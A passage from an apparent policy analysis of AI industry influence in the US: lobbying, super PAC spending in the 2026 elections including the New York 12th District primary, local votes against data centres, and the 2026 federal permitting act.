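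Later evidence is more mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often discussed comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, apparently so the rule would hold up in court. A company may therefore get a detailed response without getting the change it wanted.

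An industry can also weaken a rule without commenting on it at all. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, set out a simple model of why. Let x be the strength of the final rule. The industry wants x to be zero, and the agency would choose x_A if nobody lobbied. Let α be how costly lobbying is for the industry, and β how costly it is for the agency to have the industry push back its proposals. The agency anticipates the lobbying when it writes its proposal, and the final rule comes out at

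x = x_A − β / 2α

Suppose the agency wants a rule with a strength of 10 and β is 4. If α is 0.5, the final rule has a strength of 6. If lobbying becomes half as expensive for the industry, α falls to 0.25 and the strength falls to 2. At an α of 0.2, the strength is zero and the agency proposes no restriction. The industry then spends nothing on lobbying the agency because it already has what it wants, so no disclosure report would show its influence.

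In the same model, legislators who want a final strength of 6 in the first of these cases should give the job to an agency that would itself prefer 10, because the industry will weaken the rule. An AI regulator staffed by people who agree exactly with Congress would end up with weaker rules than Congress intended.

Company money most reliably affects who gets a meeting, how officials write the details, and how long a change takes. It has a less certain effect on votes the public is watching, because both sides mobilise and legislators have other reasons for their choice. The difference is one of degree, since policy in the 98-issue study changed about as often on obscure issues as on famous ones. Even so, AI companies can lose a public fight over a safety bill and then, when officials write the guidance, regain much of what they lost.

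### What AI companies report spending

Lobbying on AI was growing quickly before the industry set up its super PACs. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles official lobbying reports, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million for lobbying on all subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since then, and their lobbying budgets probably have too.

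These figures are easy to misread. A company must list the issues it lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so nobody can tell how much of Meta's total went to AI. American law also doesn't count several activities as lobbying, including campaigns that urge citizens to contact Congress, testimony at public hearings and formal comments on proposed rules. The count of organisations includes every one that mentions AI, whether it wants strict rules, no rules or a research grant.

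In Kang's data, 559 energy firms and associations spent $607.9 million on lobbying over two years. The top tenth accounted for 76 per cent of it, and the median across all 559 was $160,000. A list of 648 organisations may likewise contain a few dozen that matter. OpenAI's $1.76 million was small beside the spending of the largest energy lobbies, and by Kang's estimate it would not have shifted the chance of a single contested provision being enacted by even one percentage point. The leading AI developers had limited lobbying budgets during the fight over SB 1047, which suggests that this spending explains little of the result.

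### Who supplies the evidence on AI rules

Regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge, and critics fear that companies will exploit this by burying agencies in material that nobody else can check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in public comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, at ten agencies, that had led to some government response. They obtained 13,698 comments, some through freedom-of-information requests, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and anything under two pages. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

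Comments from government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms, so firms may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

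More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, who included organisations and individuals, cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. Only 10 of the 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints (papers released before peer review), compared with 39 per cent for universities.

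Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear of information capture. They add that the scarcity of cited sources conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. But a count of citations measures influence poorly, because a company can describe tests of a model that only its staff can use, giving the agency information nobody else has without citing anything. The researchers also could not test whether comments changed policy, because many proceedings never produced a rule. Their evidence counts against capture through public comments but does not address capture through meetings, staff exchanges or funded research.

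The comments the researchers set aside also illustrate how diffuse interests lose influence. About six in ten of all the comments they obtained came from individuals who wrote less than two pages. Many of these short comments were copies of a standard letter, and earlier research finds that such letters have little measurable effect on final rules. Former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey that they valued data and technical recommendations. An advocacy group that wants to influence an AI rule would probably do better to pay one engineer to write a detailed comment than to collect ten thousand signatures.

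### Which status quo the bias protects

The advantage of existing policy helps whoever prefers current law. Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, so companies that want no binding safety rules only have to block one. But California's SB 53 is also existing law, so companies that want Congress to override it have the harder task of changing policy. The federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 even though it had the President's support and was part of a bill that Congress was determined to pass.

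In the 98-issue study, defenders of the status quo with ample resources succeeded 94 per cent of the time after two years, compared with 32 per cent for challengers with similarly ample resources. These figures come from an earlier period and many kinds of policy, so they indicate which side has the advantage but not the odds for an AI bill. They suggest that the same lobbying budget is far more effective when a company is blocking a federal safety law than when it is trying to remove a state one.

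The President can change these odds more than any lobby can. When the administration pushed for change, the chance that existing policy would survive two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent. When it defended existing policy, the chance of change fell from 24 to 6 per cent. President Trump favours overriding state AI laws, which makes preemption more likely than the industry's money alone would, but his allies no longer control Congress. If he opposed a strict safety bill, its supporters would have to overcome a veto as well as the usual obstacles.

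Neither side can easily get what it wants alone, so each has a reason to bargain. A single bill could create federal safety requirements, which safety advocates want, and override some state laws, which most of the companies want. Such a bill would change two status quos at once, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that when policy does change, it usually changes substantially. Defenders of state laws also have to watch bills on other subjects. A solar tax credit from a failed energy bill later became law as part of a bank rescue, and a preemption clause could pass the same way.

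Keeping the law the same does not stop the risks from changing. In most of the fights that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, another two years under the old policy meant two more years of a familiar tax or payment rate. Two more years without a federal law on frontier models would let companies train and release several new generations of them. Delay therefore hurts safety advocates more than it hurts the losers of an ordinary lobbying fight, and lobbying money seems to be most effective at producing delay.

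The status quo protects rules much less when they rest on executive action. In 1997 the Interior Department, with President Clinton's approval, limited the land that mining companies could use for processing ore. The industry tried to get Congress to reverse the policy and won only a small exception. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his appointees withdrew the policy. A new administration could just as easily withdraw an AI safety requirement that exists only in an executive order or an agency policy, whereas opponents of a statute would have to get Congress to repeal it.

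## What AI election money achieved in 2026

Election money can be used to replace legislators or make them afraid of being replaced, whereas lobbyists have to work with those already in office. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch figures cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The money helped elect some friendly members in safe seats, but most of the candidates it supported in close races lost.

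### The cryptocurrency model

The AI super PACs copied the method of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge reserve of money, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. This can work even if voters don't care about the industry. Fortune (2024) noted that the cryptocurrency super PACs didn't mention cryptocurrency in their advertisements in battleground races.

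Fairshake's most prominent target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, then a Democratic senator from Ohio. Fairshake said its efforts were the reason he lost, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Trump won Ohio easily that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. But the threat to other senators worked if they thought the money might have made the difference.

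A super PAC can frighten many more legislators than it can afford to attack. Let A be the number of attacks it can pay for, S the number of legislators who sponsor a bill it dislikes, and d the damage that an attack does to a legislator's chance of re-election. If it picks its targets at random, each sponsor can expect to lose

(A / S) × d

Suppose the super PAC can pay for five attacks, each of which cuts the target's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Each sponsor expects to lose half a point if the bill has 100 sponsors, but five points if it has only ten. A five-point loss may make some sponsors withdraw, which raises the risk for the rest. Legislators have a collective action problem of their own, because they would be fairly safe if they all sponsored the bill, but each would rather let the others go first. The super PAC gains from every withdrawal without spending any more.

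The threat is weaker if a rival group promises to defend anyone who is attacked, because that makes d smaller. In 2026, divisions within the AI industry produced such a group.

### Two networks with an arm for each party

Leading the Future started in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

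The network's filings are a better guide to its resources than its announcements. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. In July, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, put the total at more than $75 million. Some of the promised money never came. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift* (2026) reported that in June Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group represented its views. In July, some of its employees pledged more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super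 PAC that wants tougher rules.

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. It is linked to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given the nonprofit $20 million. Sledge links to a July Reuters report about a $20 million Anthropic donation that appears to be a second gift.

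Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. A spokesman said the gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The nonprofit can spend other donations as it likes. Between April and June it passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's gift may have helped the campaign indirectly, by covering education that the nonprofit would otherwise have paid for out of that $10 million. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see who else gave. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, with no such restriction.

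The networks disagree more about who should regulate AI than about whether to regulate it. Both support some safeguards, including protection for children online. Leading the Future wants a national framework to replace state laws, while Public First opposes preempting those laws until federal rules are strong enough on their own.

### The New York primary

The two networks' most expensive fight was over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The Democratic nominee almost always wins the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir employee who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, entered the race in October 2025.

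Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores. One early advertisement said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. Bores warned that such spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Groups with money from Anthropic and its investors then spent more than twice as much to support him. That gave his opponents another argument, and in a June debate Micah Lasher, also a state assemblyman, suggested that Bores would be beholden to his technology backers (Fortune, 2026).

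Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote, ahead of Bores and, in third, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, but neither network had spent heavily on him. On election night he told Anthropic and OpenAI, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

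Reported totals for the race range from under $10 million to more than $40 million, mostly because reporters counted at different times and included different groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $9.67 million in early June, with nearly three weeks of campaigning left. Sataua, WYSU's report and the tracker together give the main parts of the total.

| Spender | Position on Bores | Amount |
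|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against | $8.1 million |
| Public First's super PACs | For | About $15 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor | For | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For | At least $0.6 million |

The two networks total about $23 million, which is WYSU's figure for groups linked to the two companies. Sledge counts $21.3 million for the same networks, but I don't think the difference matters much. All four rows total $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, which matches Rogelberg. WYSU's figure of $29 million covers all AI and technology groups. Sataua's figure of more than $40 million covers all outside money, which probably includes the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave to support Lasher.

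The result is weak evidence that the attack worked. Before most of the money arrived, observers already expected Lasher to win, and Bores had far more AI money behind him than against him. A critic of Leading the Future told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. WYSU reports that the advertising seems mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, and voters still chose a supporter of the RAISE Act. Public First also failed, because it wanted to claim credit for electing a prominent champion of AI regulation.

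### The general election

After New York the networks spent much less. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending, roughly $3 million of $59 million, had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future, which still had $34 million in the bank, spent mostly on safe seats.

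Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million on her behalf. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and won 51.1 to 46.7 per cent. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives a lower total of $4.5 million, and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) gives nearly $4.1 million. White's figure includes spending on a primary runoff that Graham won, so part of the money helped her at first.

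Sataua and White report the outcomes of other close races that the networks entered.

| Race | AI money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
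| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than which network backed the candidate. Democrats won the first five races and South Carolina, so both networks lost when they backed Republicans in those races. The only Republican winner, Ricketts, faced an independent.

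Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can make its record look impressive by backing candidates who would win anyway. After the 2026 elections, a spokesman for Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. According to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers.

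White counts 74 of the 92 races as safe and 18 as competitive. A super PAC that backed the winner in every safe race and chose by coin toss in the rest would expect to win 83, or 90 per cent. Fairshake's record is therefore about what it would be if its money had no effect.

A poor record in close races does not prove that the money was wasted either. If a super PAC raised five candidates' chances of winning from 30 to 40 per cent, it would still expect to lose three of the five races, and nobody could see its effect in the results. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio in 2026 despite $64 million of cryptocurrency money against him, but he might have won by more without it.

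The national swing to the Democrats makes the 2026 results especially hard to interpret. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, so AI money did no worse than other big money that night. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the vote were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. We can't tell much about whether supporting AI hurt them without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

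### What experiments find about persuasion

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 40 such experiments and found that the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. They then ran nine new experiments, and the average was zero again.

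This is partly because voters in a general election can see each candidate's party, and most already know which party they prefer. Campaigns persuaded people when they reached them months before the vote, but the effect had faded by election day. They also had some success against candidates with unusually unpopular positions when they put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters. That exception favours opponents of data centres over the industry, and Andrews used such a position against Graham.

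Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television advertising, which super PACs also buy. An average effect of zero does not rule out small effects that could decide a very close race.

Persuasion is easier in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little about them. By this evidence, the networks were right to spend most of their money there. The Texas Tribune reports that American Mission helped three Republicans win nominations for open congressional seats in Texas. It paid for nearly half of the advertising for one of them, Chris Gober. Its advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention artificial intelligence. A few hundred thousand dollars in a race like this can help choose someone who may hold a safe seat for many years.

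Spending on primaries did not always succeed, though. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March and mostly lost, according to Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than half of that, $10.3 million, on one failed effort to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate.

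Safe seats are also useful to the industry whichever party controls Congress. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) quotes Sledge's suggestion that the goal may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress" who can stop a bill. A few friends are more useful in the Senate, where a minority can block most legislation, than in the House, where Republicans will now be in the minority. Most of the Republicans whom American Mission helped in Texas were running for the House, so they are less useful to the industry than if their party had kept control.

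### Legislators who stay silent

Election results don't show whether the spending deterred politicians from introducing bills. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future was signaling that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry would become a target, while Public First was signaling that such a person would get help.

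There is some evidence that the threat worked before the vote. In June, Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quoted advice that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing." Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers may be afraid to anger an industry they expect to spend again. Such silence would help the companies more than winning the South Carolina seat, because they would never have to fight the bill.

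The same newspaper quotes a sceptic, the University of Texas at Austin political scientist Brian Roberts, who thinks the super PACs mostly support candidates who already agree with them. If so, the money changes who gets elected but does little to change candidates' views.

By the end of the year, legislators also had reasons to be less afraid. Bores lost, but Lasher won after supporting the same law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure over an AI transparency bill, won a race for the Utah state Senate. In the autumn, candidates in some races competed to look stronger on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's article, cites a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. The Guardrails Alliance paid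 for that poll, and voters who say they dislike a donor may never learn who paid for an advertisement. Even so, a candidate can now use an AI super PAC's support for an opponent against that opponent, as Andrews did. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from fear, and that the 2026 results have weakened it.

The effect on legislators will be easier to judge in 2027. If the threat of industry spending still deters them, members in districts with competitive primaries should be less willing than others to sponsor strict AI bills, even where their voters want such bills. This comparison would be imperfect because those members have other reasons for caution. The three frontier AI bills already before Congress show that the spending has not deterred every member from proposing legislation.

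### What the networks say they achieved

Public First overstated its success in calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan), because most of the Republicans it backed in close races also lost. The stronger evidence for its claim is that Leading the Future lost its largest general-election bet and received only half of the money it expected from the Brockmans.

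Leading the Future told The New Republic, for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that it was standing up to "dark-money" groups that supported Bores. After Bores lost, its co-founder Josh Vlasto did not claim credit, but said the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The dark-money criticism is fair in the case of Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not name its donors. But Leading the Future has paid more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, alleges that this hides which consultants and advertisers it uses. The Federal Election Commission has too few members to act on the center's complaint.

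Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough to pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. The next congressional primaries are in 2028.

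## Can opponents of data centres hold back the owners of computing power?

The AI industry's money did little in the close congressional races of November 2026, and compute owners did even worse in that day's local votes on data centres, where opponents won 40 of 41. But four weeks later, Congress passed a law that makes it easier to supply data centres with power. Opponents are strongest where a town council or a local vote decides, and much weaker where Congress does.

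### Why neighbours organise

Someone who worries about AI in general belongs to one of Olson's large latent groups. If a data centre is planned nearby, that person also joins a much smaller group, the few hundred households that may face noise from cooling equipment, demand on the local water supply and the loss of farmland.

Suppose a data centre would take $20,000 off the value of each of 200 nearby homes, a total loss of $4 million, and a lawyer, leaflets and a petition to stop it would cost $15,000. Each household's share of the gain from stopping it is 1/200, or 0.005, which is more than the 0.00375 that Olson's formula requires ($15,000 divided by $4 million). One household could therefore pay for a successful campaign alone and still be $5,000 better off. By contrast, the citizen in the earlier example, who wanted a national safety rule, had a share of one hundred-millionth.

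Neighbours also know who skipped the meeting, which makes it harder to leave the work to others. The mayor and a few councillors make the decision, and residents can vote them out.

Electricity bills can give people far from a data centre a reason to oppose it. When a utility builds power lines and substations for a new customer, it may recover the cost from all its customers. If it spends $600 million on one data centre and recovers the money over 20 years, that is $30 million a year before interest, or $30 for each of a million customers. Few people would hire a lawyer over $30 a year, but those million customers can vote, so the 200 households near the site gain allies across the state. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, says that people he visited brought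 up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

Retail energy bills have risen by nearly 40 per cent since 2020, and almost one household in five is behind on payments, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026). The advocacy group blames the AI boom. Data centres cannot explain the whole increase, since the period begins well before the boom, but they are a visible target for voters to blame.

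In Georgia, anger over electricity bills affected elections for the officials who regulate power companies. Democrats won two seats on the state's five-member Public Service Commission in special elections in 2025 and a third in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

### What voters restricted

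The 41 measures were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ohio had 21 of them. Ruddock counts thirteen states, but Mahoney and Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, both count ten.

Some measures banned data centres outright, and others stopped a planned project, tightened zoning or reversed a decision to rezone land. A bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments to restrict the largest data centres in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote. A charter is a city's basic law, so a later council cannot undo such a limit with an ordinary vote. Edgewater, Florida, also put a ban in its charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners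 who had backed the project.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

These results overstate how strongly a typical American town would oppose data centres, because they come from places where the issue was already contentious. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and people seldom collect signatures where they expect to lose. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters opposed data centres, close to the roughly three-quarters who said in national exit polls that they would not want one nearby.

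Opponents also won without a popular vote. In Socorro County, New Mexico, a foreign developer withdrew its proposal and the county commissioners unanimously approved a one-year moratorium on data-centre construction, according to the office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez. The office credits the congressman's public leadership.

### How much capacity is at stake

Small towns can refuse individual sites, but blocking a large share of capacity would depend on the states. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. That figure includes every project planned in those states, whether or not a restriction would affect it.

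An invented calculation shows how far the two can differ. If half of that capacity is in states that do pass a restriction, and half of the projects there are far enough along to escape it, then

0.45 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.11

or 11 per cent of planned capacity. Much of that would be late instead of lost, because most proposals for states are for pauses.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, published an older count of actual disputes. It found that about $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025, most of them delayed. That was well over a year before the November votes, and opposition has grown since. But announced investment is a rough measure of computing power, and developers may have moved some of the blocked projects elsewhere.

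Texas matters most. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium on data-centre construction that would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. On 21 September, before the election, the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the Texas environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, according to Stanciuc. Two sites already under construction in the state are Stargate Frontier, which is to use 1,820 megawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, which is to use 6,400 and mostly serve Anthropic. A pause on new permits would probably affect projects like these less than later ones.

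The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. Governors usually need the legislature to make a pause last, and legislators will hear from construction unions and from counties that want the tax revenue.

### The permitting act

While towns were voting, four senators were negotiating the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which would change how the federal government reviews and approves power lines, pipelines, power plants and many other projects. Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democrats Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich introduced it on 30 September. Congress had not made major changes to federal permitting since 2005, and two large attempts by Senator Joe Manchin failed in 2022 and 2024 (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*).

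The Senate passed H.R. 2347 by 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). It began as a bill to exempt damages for sexual abuse from income tax. The four senators replaced its text with their own and kept the exemption as a short final part, as the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) shows.

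#### Faster permits and weaker challenges

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Opponents of a project often sue, arguing that the study was inadequate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the September version of the bill would declare that the 1969 law prescribes a procedure and requires no particular outcome. It would also let state or tribal reviews replace a federal one if they serve the same function, and one lead agency's decision on how much review a project needs would bind the other agencies.

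The new law also cuts the time opponents have to sue over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The change hurts volunteer groups the most because they first have to find a lawyer and raise the fee, whereas a national environmental group with its own lawyers can meet the deadline.

Two other provisions help developers. One will make it harder for administrations to withdraw permits, according to Blum (2026) in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. This protects wind farms from President Trump and pipelines from a Democratic successor. The other gives federal regulators more power to approve major interstate power lines, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act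 Will Deliver*.

That matters for AI because power is, in Blum's words, "the biggest roadblock" to getting its infrastructure running. A data centre with land and chips can still wait years for a power connection.

#### Charges on data centres

In return, data centres must pay all the transmission costs they cause. Federal regulators are to make large ones pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). States can use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities must separately report the electricity they sell to data centres. A new federal programme will give local governments technical advice on data centre proposals.

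*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than under current policy. Senator Heinrich's office describes this as a ten-year figure, so the whole industry would pay about $3.5 billion more a year, compared with the hundreds of billions it spends each year on building.

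The bargain can be very good for a single company. Suppose a data centre will earn $2 billion a year once it has power, and the law adds $200 million to its grid costs but connects it a year sooner. The company would gain $2 billion from the earlier connection, so it would have reason to support the law even if the charge were several times higher.

Households gain less. King and colleagues project that the September version would cut the average household's electricity bill by $50 to $78 in 2040, or $4.20 to $6.50 a month. But a memo to congressional staff, Cha and Kircher (2026), *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, argued that the bill would speed up data centres against voters' wishes with little or no saving.

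Some of the charges would have come anyway. States and utilities have been adding tariffs for very large customers since early 2025. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that these increasingly include upfront payments, fees for leaving early and schedules for how fast demand will grow. These terms protect other customers from paying for power lines built for a data centre that closes or never opens.

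### How the act found a majority

Fifteen Democratic senators, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, and 46 House Democrats voted for the act. If all of them had voted no, it would have lost by 47 to 48 in the Senate and by 203 to 222 in the House.

Energy companies that normally compete were on the same side. Wind and solar developers need long power lines from remote sites to cities, and gas companies want pipelines. King and colleagues expect both to gain, with 17 to 249 gigawatts more clean power built by 2040 and liquefied gas exports 8 to 15 per cent higher. The American Clean Power Association, the Electric Power Supply Association, the Business Roundtable and labour unions all welcomed the act. Compute owners can use electricity from any of these sources.

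Democrats who supported it had two reasons. The first was that the old rules favoured gas. Permitting can take up to 17 years for a power line between states and under three for a gas pipeline, according to *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), a defence of the act by the climate group Evergreen Action. Developers who cannot get power from the grid build gas plants on their own sites, and they have proposed about 90 gigawatts of them. The second reason was that the charges let Democrats tell voters they had made data centres pay.

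Most environmental groups opposed the bill, including the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and Earthjustice, as did most House Democrats. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada objected that it weakened tribal sovereignty. Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds were the only Senate Republicans to vote no. Opponents knew how unpopular data centres were. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) describes a leaked transcript in which they planned, within hours of the bill's release, to link it to data centres in their messages. The *BAAJA House Tracker*, from the campaign No Dirty Data Center Deal, listed every House member's position and marked those leaving Congress.

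Heatmap judged the bill "neither all good nor all bad" on data centres, which is fair. But the tactic that won local votes failed in Congress, for reasons that fit Olson's argument. Voters in Piqua had a yes-or-no question about one building, whereas the bill ran to nearly 500 pages, mostly about other subjects, and several organised industries wanted it. The timing also helped the bill, because Congress voted after the elections and before the new members arrived. Blum reports that any version was thought less likely to pass under Democratic control in 2027.

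Supporters of the act may yet fall out over how the administration uses it. Portuondo (2026) notes in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Whitehouse wanted more renewable power, which the President has been reluctant to support. If agencies approve gas plants and stall wind farms for the next two years, the Democrats who voted for the act will have a hard time defending it.

Local zoning is the opponents' best tool. The act's list of sections includes nothing that overrides it, so towns can still refuse to allow data centres.

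### Proposals for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have gone much further, with a bill for a federal moratorium on data-centre construction. When Sanders first called for one in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has worked closely with them on the bill, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

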